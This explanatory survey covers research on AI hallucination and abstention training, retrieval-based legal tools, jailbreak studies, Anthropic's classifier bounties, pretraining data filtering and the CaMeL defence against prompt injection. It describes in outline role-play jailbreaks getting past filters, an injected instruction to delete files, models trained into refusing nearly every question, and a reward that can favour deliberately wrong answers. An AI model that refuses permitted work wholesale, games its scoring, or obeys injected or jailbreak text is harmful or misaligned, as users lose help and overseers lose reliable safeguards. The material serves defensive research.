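The questions and the model's weights stay the same throughout, so any systematic change in its replies must come from the instructions. If the model makes fewer errors when the instructions state the penalty for them, it could already recognise some of its weak answers but had no reason to withhold them. If its replies don't change, the test cannot show whether the model ignored the rule or misjudged how likely its answers were to be correct.

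Some models ignore an accuracy target stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models that had been trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The models abstained about as often when the target was 90% as when it was zero. For models like these, a clearer question is not enough, and the training has to change too.

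### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can apply the same scoring rule during training. The model writes several replies to a question with a known answer. A right reply earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ (lambda) points, and an abstention earns 0. The training software then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average replies more probable and below-average replies less probable.

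Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions, and the penalty λ is 1. The scores total 2 − 4 = −2, an average of −0.25. Relative to that average, a right reply scores 1.25, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong reply −0.75. Training therefore strongly favours the right answer on this question, slightly favours abstaining and discourages the wrong answers. Over many questions, an ideal learner would come to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded the confidence target set by the penalty, which is 50% here.

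Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared several reward schemes on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
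| Fixed penalty for wrong answers (λ = 1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75.2% |
| Reward that depends on the question (KARL) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 71.9% |

Rewarding only right answers reduced errors because the model was right more often. The model also improved on other tests, including one in biomedicine, so it had not merely learned the answers to this one. But it stopped abstaining altogether. The model trained with a fixed penalty gave 32.2 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than this model, but also 21.4 fewer right ones, or about two fewer right answers for every three errors avoided.

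KARL tries to improve on this by estimating what the model knows as training proceeds. If at least one reply in a group is right, KARL treats the question as answerable and penalises both errors and abstentions. If none is right, it rewards abstention. In the first stage of training, KARL rewards only right answers for part of the data, so that the model learns to use its knowledge before it learns to abstain. However, a lucky guess also marks a question as answerable.

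Gao and colleagues report that KARL gave 38.6 fewer wrong answers and 4.0 more right answers per hundred questions than the untrained model. Compared with the model that learned from right answers only, it gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred but also 13.6 fewer right ones. Compared with the fixed penalty, it answered 13 more questions per hundred, 7.8 of them correctly and 5.2 wrongly. If a right answer earns one point, those extra answers raise the total score when a wrong answer loses one point and lower it when a wrong answer loses three. Much of the difference between these two methods is therefore in how cautious they are.

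The same fixed penalty had a harsher effect on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, which abstained on 83% of the questions and answered only 11.9% correctly, compared with 37% with a reward for right answers only.

### Training that ends in silence

Early in training, there are many hard questions that a model gets wrong every time it tries to answer. In a group of replies to such a question, every abstention scores above the average, so the model learns to abstain more. Gao and colleagues found that these groups dominated what the model learned about abstention, and they call the result the "abstention trap". Once the model abstains on everything, all its replies score the same, so it has nothing to learn from.

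*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop answering questions it would usually get right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tested it on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer one of these easy questions fell from almost 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering stayed at 100%.

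The model used the same weights for every question, so learning to decline the hard ones also pushed it towards declining the easy ones. The reward and the penalty for straying from the original model, known as a KL penalty, should both have countered this, but they became too weak as the model answered less often. If p is the probability of answering, the effect of a small adjustment on the expected reward is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the KL penalty contains the same factor, so it fades along with the reward signal. Developers usually add this penalty, and many expect it to prevent such a collapse.

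A developer could easily miss that a model has learned to refuse every question, because the training curve would still show steady improvement. If answering everything earns an average of −0.4 points per question, refusing everything raises the average to 0.

The collapse can occur only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues chose their training mixture to ensure this. They also had the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, whereas real chatbots can refuse in many ways. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again. The experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial training.

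Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training, so the model must always answer. A small added component uses the model's internal activity to produce a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training scores c with 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer sets a threshold only when the model is deployed, and the software withholds any answer with a confidence below it.

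This score alone can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, but it would earn a perfect 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0. The researchers therefore added 2 points for a right answer, which raises the average for the honest attempt to 1.39. With this combined reward, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

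### Following a target set by the user

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk, so He and colleagues wanted a single model that would follow the accuracy target in each prompt. Other researchers had earlier varied the penalty with the target, but their model's error rate was the same for every target. Some concluded that one model could not learn so many levels of risk tolerance.

The cause was a step in a popular training algorithm called GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, which score 0. With a target of 50%, a wrong reply scores −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the final scores are −1 and +1. With a target of 90%, a wrong reply scores −9, the average is −4.5 and the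 standard deviation is 4.5. The final scores are again −1 and +1, so the severe penalty has the same effect on training as the mild one. Che and colleagues found a related effect, in which this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1 once answers become rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. Very high targets then produced penalties large enough to potentially destabilise training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for those targets. With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters responded to the prompt. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased its average abstention rate across eight tests from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

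The results were best in mathematics. On competition problems, raising the target during training at first removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

On SimpleQA, the method largely failed. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly when it had to attempt them all, so it should have declined nearly all the rest. It did decline more often than before, but without getting much better at picking which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 after ordinary training. With all eight tests pooled, the average shortfall was only 0.1 points.

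A model's token probabilities contain some information about whether its answers are correct. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured the probabilities that six small models assigned to the words of their own answers. They then trained each model to say "I'm not sure" where the probability was low, without using data on which answers were right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, though the model answered only 38% of the questions. Training on verified answers instead reduced the share to 14.9%, and the researchers could not detect a real difference between the methods.

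The method cannot catch an error that the model is sure of. Asaria and colleagues report confident errors on 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a more permissive threshold, because when the model answered 38% of questions, it gave wrong answers to only about 6% of all questions. Errors were also more common on obscure subjects. The same Llama model had an error rate of 89% on the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% on the most popular quarter.

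### Giving the model a source

Retrieval is the main engineering remedy for false answers. Unlike these training methods, it supplies missing facts. The software searches a database or the web, puts the documents it finds into the model's input, and prompts the model to answer from them.

Web search works well for short questions with settled answers. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Roughly 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. For such questions, lack of knowledge is a nearly solved problem as long as the answer is on the web.

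After a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal publishers sold research tools that drew on their own collections of real cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

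The advertisement could be literally true and still mislead, because an answer can link to a real case but describe it incorrectly. Magesh and colleagues found several kinds of errors.

The tool sometimes used the wrong source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", LexisNexis's tool relied on a document about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. Another answer applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had already overturned. Legal databases keep overruled cases, so a search can return a document that matches the question but is no longer the law.

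At other times, the tool had the right source and misread it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it presented a statement by the defendant as a finding of the court. Reasoning errors like these contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of LexisNexis's. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of LexisNexis's. Better retrieval would therefore have helped LexisNexis's tool much more than Westlaw's.

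The tools also made claims that no source supported. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. It also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, possibly because the software removed citations to law that was no longer valid after the model wrote the sentence. Such a safeguard would hide the citation a reader needs to spot the mistake.

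### Errors that survive search in newer models

HalluHard, published in February 2026, measures how often the leading models of the time still hallucinated. It contains 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and a second model generates two follow-up questions for each. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then looks up the source and checks, using the full text where possible, whether it exists and supports the claim. A true claim with a bad citation can therefore count as a hallucination, so the reported rates are higher than the rates of false claims alone.

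Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. For GPT-5.2, which reasoned before answering, it fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The questions about research papers show which errors went away:

| Model | Web search | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
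| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models mostly cited works that exist, but they often attributed claims to those works that the text does not support. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper stresses that the answers to its questions should not change. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the mistake.

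Some of this has a cause that a developer can fix. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have been describing papers they had not read. Fan and colleagues also suggest that Claude did better partly because it cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT more often used research papers.

Search did not help in every field. With it, Claude's error rate in programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's error rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Outside programming, error rates also tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, apparently because the models relied on their own earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again in later ones.

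Having models reason more before they answer may also reduce false answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. On HalluHard's legal questions, without search, a low level of reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate was 33.5% at a medium level and 25.7% at a high level, so more reasoning did not always lower it. Claude's rate stayed near 45% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

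Users can also introduce errors. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes daily tests in February 2026, in which researchers asked models with web search about BBC News reports in six languages. The models were less likely to answer correctly when the question contained a mistaken name or when they retrieved a document that lacked the necessary facts.

### Teaching a search agent to give up

When a search finds nothing useful, the model should say so, but right-or-wrong rewards do not teach it to.

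Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia for facts from several pages. Their simplest attempt gave the model a fixed reward for abstaining. When the model had no previous training in search, a reward of 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer, led it to abstain on 99.9% of the questions. This happened because searching was difficult, while abstaining earned a small but certain reward.

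The researchers then varied the reward for abstaining based on how often the model could answer each question before training. Abstaining earned little on questions it usually got right and more on those it nearly always got wrong. If the model began refusing more often than expected, the software cut the reward. They also started from a model trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches.

The model trained without a reward for abstention answered about 55 of every 100 questions correctly and 44 wrongly, and declined one. With the adjustable reward, it answered about 53 correctly and 28 wrongly, and declined 19. It gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and only about two fewer right ones, a far better trade-off than Gao and colleagues obtained without search. The comparison is only rough, because the two experiments used different models and questions. Still, a model that has just searched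 and found nothing has evidence that it lacks the answer, while a model working from memory must judge by its own confidence.

Zhang and colleagues still had to choose how strongly to encourage answering. A more cautious setting raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 66.2% to 73.8%, but the model then got only 45.8% of all questions right.

### Checking the answer from outside

A developer can also accept that the model will make mistakes and use something else to catch them. The best example is in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Even if 99 out of 100 proofs from a model contain a mistake, the checker rejects all 99. Like the placeholder in a database query, it works without anyone having to foresee the particular error.

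When a checker rejects invalid proofs, the model's error rate affects how many attempts an answer takes, but not how reliable the answer is. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being a valid proof, 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

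Running code exposes some hallucinations in programming answers. HalluHard counts invented functions, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, which does not exist in the pandas library. Python reports an error when a program tries to use such a function. But a program can run without error and still do the wrong thing, and tests catch that only in the cases somebody thought to test.

A program can confirm that a court case exists and that a quoted sentence appears in it. This check would have caught the cases ChatGPT invented for the New York lawyer, but not the *Second Life* mistake, where the quoted words appeared in the judgment as a description of what the company had said. Deciding whether a source supports a claim requires understanding the text, and the only automatic tool for that is another language model.

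HalluHard's judge is a tool of this kind. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators, who needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims about research papers. When deciding whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with the annotators' consensus 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge could find many unsupported claims before a user saw them, but it would also pass some bad claims and reject some good ones, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee a proof checker does.

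For other questions, such as a private person's unpublished birthday, an experiment has no way to check the answer. Medical advice and legal predictions can be based on accurate sources and still be wrong for the person who asked.

### Guessing, missing facts and misread sources

The incentive to guess comes closest to being a patchable fault. He and colleagues found a step that hid the penalties from the model, removed it, and got a model that also responded to targets higher than any used in training. Che and colleagues found what made their model stop answering and trained another without the problem. All these experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters and mostly short answers, so they do not show that the same fixes would work in a large commercial system that writes whole pages.

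Better incentives help only a model that can detect when it lacks a fact. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about invented paintings and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough about an obscure work for a model to recognise it, but not enough to answer the question. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that a familiar name suppressed the default refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Search can supply a missing fact if someone has published it, but these experiments found no reliable way for a model to detect such partial knowledge on its own.

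Fan and colleagues think misuse of sources is easier to reduce than errors about obscure facts, and expect it to decline if models use more computation and read the full documents properly. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 on research papers suggests that some models could have improved even with the methods of early 2026. But access to the text is not enough, since Westlaw's tool often had the relevant passage and still reported the opposite. No method in these experiments eliminated that kind of mistake.

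## Experiments that try to make safety training hold

Safety training uses a limited set of examples, but the model must apply what it learns to requests those examples don't cover. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two reasons why this often failed.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can write a request that makes them conflict, and the model may then follow the instructions instead of being safe. Wei and colleagues called this competing objectives. Their other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and styles than pretraining, so a model can understand a kind of request that it never learned to decline.

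"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. For each model and each request, at least one of 28 jailbreak methods worked.

Claude's results are an early example of a patch against role-play attacks. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 24 of the 32 requests. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and other kinds of attack still worked.

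Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not fix either problem. GPT-4's training method partly rewarded the model for staying close to its base model, so safety would compete with that goal at any model size. A more capable model can also process more kinds of input, all of which safety training has to cover. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

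These models are long out of date, but later evidence supports the prediction about scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The effort and money the developer had put into defences mattered most.

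The two causes are harder to confirm. Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for them because they could not inspect the internals of commercial models. OpenAI later found a "toxic persona" feature that persona jailbreaks activate, but this did not explain why safety training had failed to cover those jailbreaks.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks collected in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

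Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known jailbreaks and builds a filter that blocks 990 of them, or 99%. Testers who know how the filter works then write 200 new jailbreaks, learning from each failure, and the filter blocks only 90, or 45%. The first figure is useful if most attackers copy jailbreaks they find online, and the second if some are willing to put effort into developing new ones.

A filter that has learned the general idea behind an attack may stop hundreds of variations on it, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need only a few attempts to get through. So testers often report how much effort a successful attack took, as well as the share of attacks blocked.

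When researchers retested a range of published defences adaptively in 2025, most did much worse than in their original tests.

More recently, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. For each kind, Claude found a fix that did not degrade the model's capabilities. This is impressive progress on the failures the benchmarks measure, but the benchmarks are fixed tests, so a model that scores better may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

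### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best-documented defences leave the model as it is and add filters around it. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a constitution, a written list of rules about what users may ask. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of permitted and forbidden text. The developers translate and restyle these examples, then use them to train two classifiers. One screens the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developers change the rules and generate new examples.

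Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about weapons, and nobody succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one report that looked like a success but exploited an easily fixed software bug, which let the system send up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The larger problem was that this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

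Anthropic then built a version that used less computation and refused fewer requests, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

After that fixed test, Anthropic put the system online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Role play was among the most successful strategies, so persona-based jailbreaks still worked even though the system filtered both the model's input and its output.

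The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do with a real product under attack. Even so, the 339 participants needed about 3,700 hours in total.

### The 2026 successor

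The original classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so an answer could look harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that reads both together. This made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run, so the researchers added a first stage that needs less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe that reads activations Claude already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

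The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation for safeguards | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
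| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Some of those requests may be harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals is at most 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But the table's version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only part of the drop. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the new safeguards use, in total, about 1% as much computation as running the model.

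The evidence that the final system is harder to break is limited because it depends on a single success. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but if successes were independent, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Outside experts found some for the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

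An attack that bypasses the classifiers may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one successful attack on the older classifiers and to 49% under another. The researchers worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

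All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers would not stop a model from encouraging a user's delusions, which other researchers have tried to prevent by limiting drift along the assistant axis. A developer could write rules for more subjects, but in many of them harmful requests are much harder to tell from harmless ones.

### How much effort an attack takes

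The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In tests on biological misuse, this took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The experts broke the older system using a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one.

This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shows what a determined developer can achieve, not that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times from the Institute's tests of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. By the end of 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

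The hours an expert needs to jailbreak a system are an unstable measure of how well it is defended, because software can take over the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that takes an expert a day to develop by hand may take much less of the expert's time with such a tool.

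FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using software that combines known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked across every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its software would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

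Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack that other developers already had a defence against. This is strong evidence that the weaker models had patchable faults, but it is less informative about the two stronger ones because the software recombined known techniques and FAR.AI withheld some attacks. For some models, a skilled attacker who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

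### Removing the knowledge

A model cannot reveal information it never learned, whatever character it is playing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version ran such documents from the last phase of training through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

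The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions on related biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to train the missing material back in. Their resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but had no effect on the filtered models.

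Ten thousand steps of retraining is still a modest obstacle, because it took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If an article on another subject contains two sentences about a drug, their method can remove those sentences and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction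 was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, though even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

The filtered model did about as well on medical exams as guessing would, while its results in biology and other subjects did not noticeably drop. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This was surprising because earlier work on toxic text had suggested that a model must know something about a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

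Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, in medicine for example, and filtering it out of the training data takes it away from everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such material in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. Applying filtering to an existing model would also mean repeating pretraining.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the model. A model with web search might find what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have found it too, so the model may add little in such cases. This argument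 weakens as models get better at explaining and combining what they read.

Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on dispositions, which is the more serious limit for personas. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered toxic or harmful text from pretraining data, and the models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that models learn a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but can become rude or willing to help with harmful requests without any particular piece of knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A filtered model might know less about biology but still adopt a malicious persona.

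### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with prompt injection by changing the software around the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a design in which one language model sees only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but cannot instruct the first. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and operates the tools.

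Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the client whose address is in yesterday's meeting notes. The plan is to open the notes, extract the address and send the report there. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files, the files are not deleted, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the notes has no tools. The plan is like a parameterised database query in this respect.

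The hidden text might still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the report, it checks these labels against a policy, which can block the action if the recipient is not allowed to see the document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which only limits which tools a program may use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the program send private data in a plausible message.

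These checks do not require anyone to recognise the attack, and they work with a commercial model whose weights are secret. But somebody has to write policies that are strict enough to stop harmful actions without blocking legitimate work. The plans are also written in Python, and according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, some of Python's features make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying plans before they run using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

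The separation also rules out some tasks. An assistant asked to "do whatever this email asks" cannot make a full plan until it has read the email, and CaMeL prevents it from following the email's instructions. In other tasks, the answer itself can be manipulated. In the recruiter's case, CaMeL could stop a hidden sentence in a CV from making the assistant send messages or change records. But it could not guarantee a fair score, because a model still has to read the CV to judge it, and the sentence might influence that judgement.

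CaMeL also trusts the user. In persona-based circumvention the user is the attacker, so there is no untrusted text to separate from the instructions.

### Security engineering or an open problem

FAR.AI reads this evidence optimistically, concluding that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Ordinary security rarely requires perfection. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to open them, and nobody considers safes an unsolved research problem because they can be opened. On this view, safeguards are improving in the usual way. The best ones now take hours or thousands of dollars to defeat, and the cost of running them has fallen sharply. The impossibility results on filters don't contradict this view, because they rule out perfect filters but not very good ones.

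But a jailbreak that is expensive to find can be cheap to use once it is shared. If one person spent $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and shared it with 1,000 others, the cost would average about $14 per person. The resulting harm would depend on how quickly the developer detected and blocked the jailbreak, which a company can do if it monitors its own service. The UK AI Security Institute argues that even temporary protection is valuable, because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread.

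The pessimistic view is stronger on whether any defence covers the whole class of failures. The classifiers protect only listed subjects, filtering removes only knowledge that developers have identified, and CaMeL restricts only actions covered by a written policy. Each can make a particular harm much less likely, but none teaches the model to keep its limits when a user asks it to adopt another persona. Safety training was supposed to do this, but it still fails on inputs its developers did not foresee.

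So the optimistic view fits best where a developer runs the model on its own servers and can specify exactly what the model must not reveal. It fits worst for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can switch off external filters and remove trained refusals with little effort, and the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation. Of the defences tested here, only filtering the pretraining data withstood extensive retraining, and it is much better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than at preventing a dangerous character.

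## Records of released systems: error rates, and what happened after patches

Records of released systems are broader than experiments on small models or tests of safeguards in a few dangerous subjects. Outside testers publish error rates for new models, journalists and judges find mistakes in real use, and developers sometimes explain what they patched and why. But nobody controls the conditions as an experimenter would, so these records are harder to interpret.

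### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested leading models on factual questions since November 2025 with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used a language model to write the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The models answer from memory, without web search.

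What a model knows still matters when it can search, because it has to choose the search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know what MCP stands for might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

The benchmark has three measures. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines to answer 20. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 40 questions it did not get right, is 50%. Its net score is 60 − 20 = 40, because a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a declined question adds nothing. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives the same points when the confidence target is 50%.

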